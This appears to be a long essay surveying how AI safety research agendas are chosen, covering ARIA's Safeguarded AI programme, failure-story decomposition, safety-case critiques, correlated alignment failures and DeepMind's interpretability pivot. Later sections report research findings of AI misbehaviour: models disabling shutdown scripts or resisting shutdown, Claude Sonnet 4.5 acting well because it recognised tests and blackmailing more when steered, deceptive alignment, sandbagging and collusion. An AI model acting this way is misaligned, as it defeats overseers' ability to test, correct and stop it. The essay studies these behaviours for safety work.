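The conclusion depends heavily on the 50% accident risk, which Dalrymple chose as the least confident assumption and did not estimate from evidence. With his other numbers unchanged, if the risk is below about 34%, a player does better by going mainstream against a cautious rival, so trusting the rival to be cautious would no longer be enough to keep that player cautious. Governments that think the risk is 10% would not believe they were in the game he describes, even if every technical part of the programme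 succeeded.

### Stopping the machine learning award

For the £18 million award, ARIA (2025) first offered up to five teams three and a half months of funding to write full proposals, then opened the main competition to everyone, with a deadline of 1 October 2025. Applicants had to propose a way to measure progress on each part of the work, find out how well off-the-shelf tools already performed, and predict the results over two years, taking general AI progress into account.

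That last question concerned the plan's weak point. If ordinary models were going to improve nearly as fast without a specialised team as with one, the £18 million would add little.

ARIA never made the award. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an interview ARIA published on 28 November 2025, Dalrymple said that every leading model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. Measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI capabilities, had also exceeded expectations. He now thought many of the abilities the programme needed would "come online soon by default".

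Dalrymple had not considered abandoning the competition at such a late stage. But when he told ARIA's chief technology officer that he would probably select nobody, the officer suggested stopping at once. "Once I realised that was a real option, I quickly agreed," Dalrymple said. The chief executive then approved the decision on a call.

Later evidence mostly supports his forecast about proofs. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, a 2026 letter by Nora Ammann, Dalrymple's successor as director, cites a 2025 benchmark of more than twelve thousand software specifications. Off-the-shelf models wrote code and proved it correct for 82% of the tasks in one proof language, 44% in another and 27% in a third. Ammann also describes a team at the Lean FRO, which develops the proof language Lean, that used general-purpose AI to translate the widely used compression library zlib into Lean. The team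 proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original data. The AI had no special training in theorem proving, the kind the £18 million would have paid for.

The evidence is weaker for the rest of the cancelled work. Besides finding proofs, the organisation was supposed to help experts build world models and to train controllers whose behaviour could be verified. The METR trend that Dalrymple pointed to measures how long a software task a model can complete, which is weak evidence of whether anyone can certify a neural network that runs a power grid. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the new thesis of May 2026, that a direct proof that such a network keeps the grid stable still "may not be tractable". She wants the tooling to support certificates that are trained neural networks, so part of the machine learning problem seems to have moved into another area.

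ARIA also lost the conditions it had attached to the award. The plan was to develop a potentially dangerous capability inside a secure non-profit with a public-interest board. When general models supply the capability instead, it comes with whatever security and governance their developers have chosen. A backward plan can specify both a component and the conditions for building it, but an outside supplier may deliver only the component.

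### Dropping the physical applications

The applications area changed next. According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), nine teams had won places in it. One team, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of their processes. ARIA had planned to choose two to four applications like this in 2026 and fund them until they had a product or a working trial.

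In early 2026 ARIA dropped this second stage, though it let the existing pilots finish and considered extending a few. ARIA explains on its *Safeguarded AI* page that AI progress had falsified "the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". The physical demonstrations were meant to show a safer way of giving people access to powerful AI than an open-ended chat service. They would have been more persuasive if developers had withheld the most dangerous models and needed another way to profit from them.

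The May 2026 thesis made the change of direction official. Ammann moved the £18 million to tooling and turned to making society more resilient to AI-assisted attacks. She judged that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, but did not say how likely she had previously thought it was or which events had changed her mind.

Cybersecurity became the first application. Models can now find software flaws that experts missed for decades, and attackers need only one to break in. Ammann argues that finding and patching flaws helps attackers and defenders about equally, except that defenders also have to install each patch. A proof can rule out a whole class of flaws at once, but proofs used to be too expensive for most software. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code.

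In its August 2024 call, ARIA described verified software as highly suitable for a simplified gatekeeper, but rejected this application because AI researchers already thought it possible and valuable. ARIA's mission is to change what people think is possible, so it preferred projects that seemed less likely to work. That preference is reasonable for a funder of high-risk projects, but it doesn't follow from the safety claim, and it ruled out what ARIA now considers the most urgent use of the tools.

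Verified software is also an easier test than the one Dalrymple set. Much of the difficulty in the original claim is describing the physical world well enough that a proof about the description also applies to the world. With software, as ARIA noted in 2024, the world model is implicit in the specification. Success in cybersecurity would show that AI can make proofs easy to produce. It would leave open whether anybody can put a trustworthy bound on harm from a system that runs a power grid or a hospital's drug supply, a goal Ammann still hopes to reach later. The programme is due to end in December 2027.

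### What survived and what the change says about the method

The 2026 thesis still includes all the needs that follow from the claim itself, which are models, specifications, certificates and checkers, and the programme left the tooling teams' contracts and objectives unchanged. This only modestly supports the original decomposition, because Ammann had helped run the programme from the start and ARIA had already signed those contracts. Still, one would expect these needs to last, because nobody can prove that a system meets a specification without having one, however good the AI becomes.

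Specifications matter more now because, if AI systems can produce proofs easily, most of the remaining risk is that somebody proved the wrong thing. The zlib theorem, for example, concerns files that the library itself has compressed. Proving that a corrupted file sent by an attacker can't cause harm requires a different theorem. The £20 million cybersecurity call in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026) therefore paired the teams writing proofs with an independent team that attacks the finished software, looking for whatever the specifications left out.

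The forecasts that failed were about what other people would do. Dalrymple expected that a specialised organisation would have to build the machine learning components, and ARIA's applications plan assumed that developers might keep dangerous models out of general use. The hope that governments would converge on gatekeepers has faded, though it has not been strictly refuted. None of these forecasts follows from the mathematics of a safety guarantee, but each helped determine where the money went.

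One can read this as a success for working backward. Because Dalrymple had written down what each area was for, ARIA could see which reason no longer applied and drop that area without abandoning the others. The direct loss was small because ARIA cancelled the £18 million award before making it. What was lost was the grants for writing proposals and the time of applicants, who had to prepare up to 50 pages and find at least £3.6 million in conditional outside funding. A plan that nobody ever revised would be more worrying, and industries have had to revise their technology roadmaps too.

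However, the written assumptions did not trigger the decision. Dalrymple's thesis did not specify how much general AI progress would make the machine learning area unnecessary, or when to check. ARIA asked applicants that question in June 2025, after the competition had opened, and the cancellation came out of a conversation. The assumption about dangerous models is even less explicit in the original thesis, where the closest statement is a hope that the world would use frontier AI "only via assemblages that provide quantitative safety guarantees". ARIA called this a hypothesis when it announced that events had falsified it.

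The complaint that ARIA fixed its spending too early is therefore partly right. ARIA had settled on a single £18 million grant before it opened the first machine learning call in 2025, and it kept the money in reserve while general models improved. The complaint is stronger for the applications area, where ARIA paid for pilots for a second stage that never took place. Some of that work may still be useful to the tooling teams, because the pilots produced models and test problems. ARIA has not published how much the pilots produced.

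Starting late would also have had drawbacks. The tooling teams needed years to develop their languages, and Dalrymple could not have known in early 2024 how quickly models would learn to write proofs. A better plan might have committed early to work the safety claim needs regardless, and more slowly to work that commercial developers had their own reasons to do. Working backward from the claim identifies the work it needs, but not which work developers would do anyway. In effect, Dalrymple based his decision to cancel the award on neglectedness, one of the criteria in the ITN method.

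ARIA's cybersecurity work has a shorter planning cycle. Under the May 2026 call, teams spend six weeks building and verifying a piece of software, which then comes under attack for a week. In the eighth week they choose a new target to match what AI can do by then. On this schedule, teams should catch a bad guess about AI progress within a couple of months, at least for the choice of targets. ARIA has since awarded £22 million to eight projects.

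It will not catch every assumption about suppliers. Ammann lists as an open question whether developers can keep their most advanced models reasonably steerable through 2030. The programme can tolerate an untrustworthy model that searches for proofs, because the checker rejects bad proofs. But it also wants models to help people write the specifications, where a subtly wrong answer will get through unless a person notices it.

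## Working back from failures instead of from a claim of safety

UK AISI and ARIA both began with a claim they wanted to be able to make about a safe system. Researchers can instead begin with an account of how an AI system would cause a disaster, then look for work that would interrupt it. This approach leads to a different list of research topics.

### Interrupting a story of disaster

One alignment researcher explains the difference with a bomb that is about to explode near some people. Someone working backward from success might reason that nobody will get hurt if they defuse the bomb, that defusing it requires knowing about bombs, and that they should therefore take a bomb disposal class. There is no time for a class, and the plan fails because the person settled at the first step on defusing the bomb, which is only one way to keep people safe.

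The alternative is to describe exactly how the bomb would hurt people. The timer reaches zero and activates a diode, which lets current flow from the battery into the explosive. The explosion throws out bits of metal, which hit people because they are close by and nothing is in the way. Each step suggests a remedy, such as stopping the timer, disabling the diode, cutting the circuit, moving the people, putting up a barrier or giving them armour.

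A safety case needs all its premises to hold, whereas breaking any one step in a failure story is enough to stop it. Someone choosing what to research can therefore look for the step that seems easiest to break. This works only if the story is complete, because the failure could still happen by a route that nobody described.

The researcher applied this to an argument by Richard Ngo about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. In Ngo's argument, people will build AI systems much more intelligent than themselves, and these systems will pursue large, long-term goals. The goals will differ from what people want, so the systems will end up controlling humanity's future. Economic incentives make it hard to stop companies from building such systems or deploying them quickly, so the researcher concentrated on the claims about goals and broke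 them into smaller claims. Six research questions came out:

- How can developers train systems without making them pursue goals?
- Which useful tasks, such as predicting data, don't require a system to pursue goals?
- What would keep a system's goals from growing in scope?
- How can people give a system complicated goals more accurately?
- How could a system stay safe even if its goals are slightly wrong?
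- Are there simple goals, such as imitating people, that are safe to give a powerful system?

Debate shapes most of UK AISI's sketch, but here it is only one candidate answer. Winning a debate might be a simple goal that is safe to give a system and does not grow into something larger. Someone working from these six questions would have no particular reason to study obfuscated arguments or the stability of a debate unless they had already chosen debate.

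The list also omits an obvious field, research on AI control, which the Alignment Project now funds. In Ngo's last step, misaligned systems gain control. Whether they do depends partly on how tightly people constrain them, and control research tries to break that step. The field is missing because the researcher made a quick judgement about incentives, thought the step seemed likely to be true, and saved effort by not expanding it.

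The researcher acknowledges another weakness, which is that people may work hard to defeat a bad argument. For example, someone who fears that an AI system will remove its own constraints by rewriting its code might design safeguards against self-modification, which would accomplish little if the real danger is something else.

The other concerns how likely things are to go well by default. If a programmer checks the first ten lines of a thousand-line program and finds no bug, that is a little reassuring, but it doesn't show that the program works. People who think advanced AI will be dangerous unless somebody finds a strong reason to expect otherwise will see most blocked stories the same way, so they have more reason to work backward from a claim of safety. Removing specific dangers is worth much more to people who expect the first serious attempt at alignment to have a fair chance of succeeding.

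### Objections from safety engineering

Established safety engineering also starts from possible harms. Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety engineering and law at the University of York, describe the usual order. Engineers define the system and its setting, list the hazards, eliminate the ones they can, and make the rest less likely or less severe. The person responsible, called the risk owner, then decides whether to accept the remaining risk. The safety case contains a record of these steps and the argument that they were enough.

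They illustrate this with the danger that a model helps someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A model can do this because its training data includes the relevant science, and there is too much data to remove every trace. The developer therefore trains the model to refuse, using reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of the model's answers steer its training. Some harmful requests still succeed, so the developer adds deliberative alignment, which teaches the model to recall written safety rules and reason about them before it answers. The risk owner may then accept the remaining risk, along with the model's greater tendency to flatter, which is a side effect of training on human ratings.

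By this standard, the York authors think, much of the AI literature uses the wrong kind of argument. It treats a system as safe to release because its developers looked for problems and found none. Aircraft engineers also run tests, for example to see what a bird strike does to a propeller, but they call an aircraft safe because of decisions they made throughout its design, not just because it didn't crash during testing.

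This affects research priorities because an argument about the moment of release mainly needs better tests. An argument about a system's whole life also needs evidence about the company and about earlier decisions, such as what data to train on or whether to build a more capable kind of model whose reasoning people cannot read. Feakins and colleagues take UK AISI to imply that arguments from a developer's organisation and culture matter only for weaker systems. They think the opposite is more plausible, since a company with an opaque and powerful model depends more on its staff being careful.

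The York researchers also question which harms the AI literature covers. Clymer and colleagues define a catastrophe as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. A badly specified goal can do harm on any scale, and the York researchers ask whether it becomes a hazard only once the damage passes that threshold. The threshold keeps an analysis manageable, but it may also exclude the small failures that would give early warning of large ones. The insulin pump's makers, for example, learned about allergic reactions from ordinary use.

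Their broadest objection is to the reason AI researchers give for using safety cases at all, which is that nuclear power and aviation use them. If the AI version keeps the name but drops the methods, the record in those industries no longer supports it. This is a fair point about consistency, although there is little empirical evidence behind that record.

The complaint about release also applies to some sketches much more than others. It fits inability arguments well, because they consist largely of tests on a finished model. It would be harder to say that the debate sketch ignores how a system is made, because two of its four main premises are about training. Feakins and colleagues do not include the debate sketch among the four works they cite for this complaint.

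### Ten pieces of evidence for two hazards

Feakins and colleagues then present their own argument. Its top claim is that an AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact in its operating context, such as a public service or part of a transport network. They divide this claim by hazard, using CBRN assistance and deceptive alignment as examples. A deceptively aligned model behaves as its developers want during training while concealing different goals. For each hazard, the developer has to show that there are sufficient controls during development, at deployment and afterwards.

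They ask for four results on deceptive alignment:

- Training that rewards good reasoning as well as good answers has made the model's stated reasoning a more faithful account of how it reaches its answers.
- Examination of the model's internal workings shows that it rarely knows it is being tested.
- Deliberative alignment has reduced deceptive behaviour by some percentage.
- Monitoring after release detects unfaithful reasoning nearly as well as human reviewers do.

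The other six results concern CBRN weapons. The developer would show how much filtering the training data reduced harmful answers compared with earlier models, and how much further human feedback and stronger prompts reduced them. It would report how many hours of attack it took a tester to get round the model's written rules. It would also have to show that unverified users cannot reach the relevant capabilities, that only identified organisations can retrain the model, and that monitoring catches harmful output after release.

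Debate appears once among the ten, as an alternative way to make reasoning more faithful, but the sample evidence there comes from the other method. A funder using this argument would mostly pay engineers to measure and improve existing techniques, while one using the debate sketch would pay theorists to find out whether certain techniques are possible, such as a way to guarantee that a model has not held back during training.

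The lists differ partly because their top claims differ. UK AISI's hypothetical system works inside a sealed datacentre for the company's own staff, so UK AISI had little reason to discuss strangers asking for help with a weapon. But the lists also differ on deception, which worries both groups. Buhl and colleagues ask what would prove that training had left no room for a hidden strategy. The York argument relies on how much deceptive behaviour fell in tests, which is easier to establish but less conclusive, because a model that recognises a test could behave well until it is over.

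The York team evidently saw this problem, since one of their four results is about whether the model knows it is being tested. But that result depends on the examination being able to detect such knowledge, and their diagram doesn't include that premise. They found a similar flaw in the published cyberattack example. Nearly all the numbers in their argument are also left as "X%", with no indication of how large X should be. A 50% fall in harmful answers might be plenty for one model and far too little for another.

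Their argument does handle omissions more openly than the sketches do. The list of hazards ends in "etc", and it has a separate claim attached, which the developer would have to defend, that the list is complete and relevant. This claim has no evidence yet and may be the hardest in the diagram to support. But a reader looking for gaps will at least see it, unlike the hazards missing from the Nimrod safety case.

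### Techniques that fail together

Several of the ten results could go wrong for the same reason. For example, if a model is good at hiding what it is doing, both the tests of deliberative alignment and the monitoring after release could give misleading results. Engineers usually rely on defence in depth, using several protections so that one can fail without causing an accident. This helps less when the protections can fail for the same reason.

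*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives an example of how much correlation between failures can matter. A single technique with a 1% chance of failure leaves a 1% chance of disaster. Ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time, independently, leave a chance of one in ten billion. If the ten always fail together, the chance is 10%, which is worse than using the single technique.

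Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques. Two train a model on ratings, one using ratings from people and the other using ratings from another AI system. Weak-to-strong generalisation uses a weaker supervisor to train a more capable model. Iterated amplification has a person split hard tasks among AI helpers and then trains a stronger system on the combined results. Representation engineering finds and alters the patterns inside a model that correspond to ideas such as honesty. The other two are debate and Scientist AI, Yoshua Bengio's proposal for a system that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own.

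They considered seven conditions that might defeat these techniques, and judged each of the 49 pairs of technique and condition by reasoning from the published literature, without running experiments or estimating probabilities. For example, they marked debate as vulnerable to extreme AI capabilities because a human judge might be like a gorilla judging a debate between people.

| Condition | Techniques judged vulnerable |
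|---|---|
| Safety costs more than developers will pay | Scientist AI, iterated amplification; debate unclear |
| AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate; Scientist AI unclear |
| Models become strongly deceptive early in training | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering |
| AI systems collude with each other | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate; Scientist AI unclear |
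| Training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Judging work is not much easier than doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Good behaviour learned in training carries over to new situations in dangerous ways | All except Scientist AI |

They found a vulnerability in 27 of the 49 combinations and were unsure about another three. The techniques that fit most easily into current training share the most weaknesses. AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation have the same six, and human feedback has five of those six. A company that used all three would have much less protection than it might expect from three techniques.

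Dung and Mai draw three main research priorities from this. They want public money for Scientist AI and iterated amplification, which have few of these weaknesses but cost more than competing companies are likely to pay. They want researchers to combine debate with representation engineering, because each seems to work where the other fails. They also want more work on how behaviour learned in training carries over to new situations, since six of the seven techniques depend on it.

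The last recommendation has the best support. The case for iterated amplification is weaker than it looks in the table. Dung and Mai write in their discussion that its AI helpers might deceive people or collude, but the table marks it as having neither weakness. Counting those two would give it four weaknesses instead of two.

The proposed combination depends heavily on the judgement that debate withstands early deception. Dung and Mai base this judgement on theorems showing that honest strategies win, provided that debate succeeds. Buhl and colleagues, who know the same theorems, suspect that debate training is most likely to fail because a system deliberately holds back, which is a form of early deception. If they are right, early deception could make both techniques fail at once. The resources debate requires are a different sort of problem from the rest, because adding a less demanding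 technique does not reduce them.

### What shared failures do to a research list

Suppose technique A fails with probability *p*, and technique B fails with probability *q* when A has failed. Adding B lowers the chance that every technique fails from *p* to *pq*, a reduction of *p*(1 − *q*). For a given *p*, this reduction depends on how often B works when A has failed, not on B's overall reliability.

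Suppose techniques A and B each fail 10% of the time, always together. Then *q* is 1, and adding B to A does not reduce the chance of failure. A third technique, C, fails 20% of the time but independently of A, so adding it reduces the chance of joint failure from 10% to 2%. A funder who scored the three separately would rank C last, yet someone who already has A should choose C over B. Dung and Mai conclude that research should often favour a less reliable technique if it fails in different circumstances.

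This applies to techniques that back each other up, but the effect is reversed for premises that must all be true. Two independent premises that are each 90% likely have an 81% chance of both being true, but if they are always either both true or both false, the chance is 90%. So before discounting one of two similar projects, a funder has to know whether they offer alternative protections or support different parts of one argument. The funder can learn this from a sketch of the argument, but not from a plain list of projects.

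The table alone is not enough to determine *q*, because two techniques might share six improbable weaknesses or one that is almost certain to matter. Dung and Mai also studied only ways of training and designing models. They left out monitoring, evaluations and other safeguards around a model, which they consider promising partly because these work so differently. Most of the York argument's CBRN evidence concerns such safeguards or the filtering of training data, so the table is of little use for judging whether those protections would fail together.

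One critic objects to the whole approach because a capable AI system could act as an intelligent enemy and cause several failures at once that would not normally coincide. People's advance estimates of the correlations would then mean little. This is a serious objection to multiplying probabilities, and the figure of one in ten billion should not reassure anyone about such a system. It is a weaker objection to searching for shared weaknesses, because an enemy would look for the conditions that defeat everything at once.

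### How the division determines the agenda

All of this work aims to prevent disasters from advanced AI, and much of it draws on the same literature. UK AISI divided a claim about honesty and arrived at problems in game theory and learning theory. Dividing a story about dangerous goals produced questions about how goals form. Feakins and colleagues divided the problem by hazard and by stage of a system's life, which led them to data filtering, access checks and monitoring. Dung and Mai compared techniques by their weaknesses and arrived at generalisation and Scientist AI. A research agenda therefore depends at least as much on how the problem is divided as on the goal, and the goal doesn't show which division is right.

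A funder could look for problems that come up under several decompositions. The clearest example is that a model's behaviour in training may not carry over to new situations. UK AISI's debate sketch relies on that behaviour carrying over, the story of disaster depends on goals growing in scope, and Dung and Mai found the problem almost everywhere they looked. Feakins and colleagues at York want monitoring after release, partly to guard against it. This agreement is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than four independent findings would be, because Feakins and colleagues and Dung and Mai both cite the debate sketch. A danger that the whole field has overlooked would also be missing from every list.

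UK AISI defends its sketches on the grounds that a detailed draft, even a wrong one, is easier to check for flaws. For example, in one kind of safety case, a red team tries to break the controls around a model. A general version contains only the claim that the red team failed, while a detailed one has to cover where the model runs, what the controls are, and whether the red team may keep trying new ways to manipulate the model. A critic can then object that real attackers would have more attempts. UK AISI also sees the field's wide disagreements as a reason to publish sketches early, so that people have something definite to argue about, and it expects many of the lessons to hold even if the details change.

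Detailed sketches have a mildly favourable record so far. An outside reader quickly spotted a possible gap in the debate agenda, and complexity theorists found a real error in the theorem behind it. Both were reacting to details, but neither questioned whether honesty was the right claim to divide. Detail may even discourage that question by giving readers so much else to check. UK AISI would combine its sketches with more general templates, which cover more systems in less detail.

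Lists of failures could help here, since they give a reader something outside the sketch to compare it with. But anyone who works back from failures and finds no more still has to explain why they would have found any that remained. UK AISI points out that a search for problems is only reassuring if there is good reason to trust it, for example because the red team was skilled and had a strong incentive to succeed.

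## Google DeepMind's interpretability team and the limits of curiosity

UK AISI, ARIA and the York engineers all had some idea of how their results would be used before they chose what to study. The mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, which Neel Nanda leads, started instead from a promising technique and spent much of 2024 improving it on a measure that turned out to be a poor indicator of its usefulness. By December 2025 the team had given up hope of fully decoding neural networks and was choosing projects by what they might help people do.

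### Looking inside a model

Developers design a language model's training but do not decide what it learns. As the model processes text, it turns each word or piece of a word into a long list of numbers, called an activation, and transforms these numbers layer by layer until it predicts what comes next. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes mechanistic interpretability as the study of these internal workings and how they relate to behaviour. The most ambitious researchers want to reverse-engineer the whole network. In a December 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda says the field had become attached to the idea of understanding a model so completely that one could be sure it contained no deception. Such complete understanding would fill some of the largest gaps in a safety case.

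Activations are hard to read because a single number usually helps to represent many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second neural network that tries to separate them. It rewrites each activation *x* as a sum:

*x* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₘ*d*ₘ

Each *d* is a fixed pattern of numbers, called a feature, and each *f* is the strength of that feature in the text. There may be many thousands of features. In the standard design, training minimises the squared difference between *x* and the sum, plus a penalty on the total of the *f*s, so nearly all the *f*s are zero for any one word. Researchers then look at the texts in which a feature is strong and try to name it.

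The two parts of this training goal conflict. An SAE that uses more features at once can match the activation more closely, but the result is harder to interpret. Researchers therefore compared designs by how much error remained when each used about the same number of features. For a while, the team judged its own progress this way.

### Better scores and disappointing tests

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, gives the team's account of that period. Some new designs improved the score, and researchers hit no major failures when they applied SAEs to the largest models. But an error of zero was unrealistic, and nobody could say how much error was acceptable or what a slightly lower error would make possible. After six months, the team felt it had learned little about whether SAEs would make models understandable.

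Google DeepMind's team learned more by testing SAEs on a practical task. In spring 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported trying to detect when a user was asking for help with something harmful. A common tool for this is a linear probe, which multiplies each number in an activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and flags the request if the total is high enough. The SAE version used the strengths of a few features instead of the raw numbers. The researchers expected it to do better on unfamiliar requests, because a probe with only a few meaningful inputs is less likely to learn accidental patterns in the training data.

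The team made the task difficult by including training examples that hid a harmful request inside a jailbreak, which is text designed to get round a model's refusals. Other training examples only looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous question. The 3,850 unfamiliar examples came from different collections and used different tricks, such as asking the model to repeat the dangerous question in capital letters.

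The linear probes were almost perfect, even on the unfamiliar requests. A probe that used a single SAE feature could not fit the training data. A probe that used about twenty features fit the data and did well on new requests of the same kind, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probes on the unfamiliar requests, where Smith and colleagues had hoped for an advantage. Training the SAE further on conversations closed only about half the gap. Linear probes trained on the SAE's reconstructions of the activations also did worse than those trained on the originals, which suggests that the reconstruction error contained information about harmful intent that the task needed.

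A single test is weak evidence against a technique. The SAE could have been working properly if the model does not represent harmful intent as one concept, and Smith and colleagues say they would not have changed direction because of this result alone. But other groups had found SAEs disappointing for steering a model's behaviour and for unlearning (making a model lose particular knowledge). Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), including Nanda, also found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple methods could match SAEs on several tasks where SAEs had looked promising. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, they describe being fooled repeatedly by good results that disappeared once they looked harder for a simple method to compare with, which they found discouraging "because we really wanted SAEs to win".

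Later work helps explain how good scores could accompany weak results. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested SAEs on artificial data built from known features, so their output could be checked against the right answer. Three of four leading designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, while accounting for about 71% of the variation in the data. Real activations may differ from the artificial ones, but a score that can look respectable when more than nine tenths of the features are missing is a poor guide to progress.

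Throughout the period it regrets, the team had a metric to improve but no good reason to think that improving it would help with anything else. Its research had a clear goal, so it would be a mistake to blame all this on curiosity.

### What exploration found

SAEs did better when researchers didn't know what they were looking for. Oscar Obeso and Javier Ferrando, whom the team supervised, were using SAEs to study why models make up facts. They came across some features that were strong when the text mentioned a person or thing the model knew about, and others that were strong when the model didn't know about it. By changing the strength of these features, they could make the model invent an answer when it would otherwise have admitted ignorance, or say it didn't know the answer to a simple question.

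Google DeepMind values this result more as evidence that SAEs can reveal things nobody expected than for what it shows about made-up facts. Future models may work differently, so a method of discovery is more likely to remain useful than a fact about a current model. Researchers have also used SAEs to find a goal that other researchers had deliberately hidden in a model.

Smith and colleagues also used SAEs to find a flaw in their own experiment. Their harmful and harmless prompts came from different collections, so small differences in formatting, such as ending in a bracket, distinguished the two sets. They removed these differences before comparing the probes, which slightly favoured the linear probes because those might otherwise have relied on the brackets. But Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler methods could also spot flaws of this kind.

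Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) may be weak tools for acting on known concepts but strong tools for discovering unknown ones. This fits most of the results on both sides. Google DeepMind's team reached a similar view and stopped most of its basic research on SAEs, but kept them for exploring puzzling behaviour.

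### Choosing a project by its use

The team now recommends starting with a theory of change for how the research could help AGI go well. From that, researchers choose a stepping-stone goal, which the team calls a North Star. They usually can't test it directly, because it concerns models that don't exist yet, so they look for a proxy task they can measure on today's models. A proxy task is good enough if succeeding at it would convince them that they had moved closer to the goal. Reducing an SAE's reconstruction error is a bad proxy task by this standard, because the team cannot name a goal that it clearly serves.

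Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang followed roughly this order in a project the team supervised. Training data sometimes contains misleading cues that nobody can realistically remove, such as hints to a capable model that it is in training, and they wanted to control what a model learns from such data. As a proxy task, they used training data with a misleading cue in every example and tried to stop the model from learning the cue without changing the data. After trying several methods that failed, they succeeded by blocking the parts of the activations that corresponded to the unwanted concept while the model trained.

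Researchers can still start from curiosity, but the team wants them to explore somewhere likely to be useful. It suggests, for example, studying models that reason at length before answering, or real cases in which a model deceived someone. It is more sceptical of toy models and very small language models, whose quirks may not appear in large ones. The team itself aims to explore freely for about two weeks and then look for a task that would show whether the findings are real. If researchers can't find one, they should try something else, though they may extend the time once first.

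Constantin Venhoff and Iván Arcuschin's project shows how this can work. They compared a reasoning model's predictions for each word with those of the base model it was built from. The predictions differed most at the start of certain sentences, especially ones beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model went back to reconsider a step. Given the word "Wait", the base model could reconsider fairly well by itself. Perhaps, then, reasoning training had mostly taught the model when to use skills it already had. To test this, they let the base model write the answers and used the reasoning model only to signal when to go back. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

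The team wants researchers on any project to try the simplest methods first and to invent new ones only if those fail. In one of its own investigations, a model was solving mathematics problems on a computer that was due to shut down before the model could finish. Sometimes the model disabled the shutdown script, even when asked to allow the shutdown. The team read the model's written reasoning and found that what looked like self-preservation was confusion about which instruction took priority. When the prompt made clear that the shutdown came first, the model always complied. Another organisation, Palisade, later found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted shutdown even with that clarification.

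This investigation depended on reasoning that people could read. Shah and Farquhar (2026), who work on AGI safety at Google DeepMind, argue in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that written reasoning should be informative on hard tasks because a model needs it to reach the right answer. But in December 2026, UK AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, so reading the reasoning, the simplest method, may soon stop working.

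### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the missing misbehaviour

The team's favourite example comes from Anthropic, a rival AI company. In Anthropic's existing alignment tests, its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved 0% of the time. Earlier models had done worse, but part of the apparent improvement came from Sonnet recognising tests much better and choosing the most ethical action to pass them.

Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic dealt with this by steering the model. They recorded Sonnet's activations for a prompt that described a test and for one that described a conversation with a real user. The difference between the two was a steering vector, a list of numbers that roughly represented being in a test. Subtracting this vector from Sonnet's activations while it worked made it less inclined to treat the situation as a test, and the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

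In Google DeepMind's terms, the theory of change is that developers need to measure how well aligned future models are. The stepping-stone goal is to stop models acting differently under test, and the proxy task is to suppress such behaviour in a model that already shows it. The simplest method, using a vector from a single pair of prompts, worked best. SAEs did no better, although researchers had put great effort into them, partly in the hope of finding cleaner representations of concepts such as being tested. Suppressing the behaviour also did not require a detailed understanding of how Sonnet recognised a test.

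Sonnet's true rate of misalignment could be higher or lower than 8%. It could be higher because the vector only partly suppressed the awareness of being tested. It could be lower because the vector might contain other concepts, and subtracting them might have caused some of the bad behaviour. The team doubts that this happened but considers it important to check. It also thinks current alignment tests are contrived. The safest conclusion is that 0% was misleading.

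The example also departs from the procedure, which starts with a theory of change and works down to a task. According to Google DeepMind, Lindsey's team instead wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking that it was in real use, and found that it blackmailed people more often. Several other vectors stopped Sonnet from mentioning tests without having this effect, so the researchers had to explore further to understand the results. They could not just choose the vector that produced the most misbehaviour, because it might have caused the misbehaviour rather than revealed it.

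Another of Lindsey's projects, led by Christina Lu, began with the vague question of what a chatbot's "Assistant" character is. The researchers experimented for a month or two before they found a direction in the activations that seemed to represent the character. Only then could they move on to practical tasks, such as making the model harder to jailbreak. Google DeepMind's team concedes that the project might have gone nowhere if the researchers had insisted on a proxy task from the beginning. A strict two-week limit with one extension might also have stopped it.

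The team thinks Lindsey's group can work under looser rules because it has unusually good judgement and early access to new models, where there is plenty left to discover. This is plausible, but it makes the advice harder to test, because if long exploration succeeds, one can always credit the researchers' judgement.

### When the task is a poor stand-in

People who optimise a proxy task may get better at it without getting closer to the goal. The team gives the example of a lie detector that works only when a model openly thinks something like "I should lie now". The detector could score very well on a test made of such cases but miss a model that deceived people more carefully.

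In an exercise by Samuel Marks and colleagues, one group trained a model to have a hidden goal and other groups tried to discover it. This is a good proxy task in many ways, because it tests whether researchers can understand a model and has a known answer. But the investigators received documents that included some obviously suspicious ones from the model's training. Some of their solutions therefore amounted to an elaborate search through documents, and the DeepMind team doubts that this would work on a goal that arose on its own.

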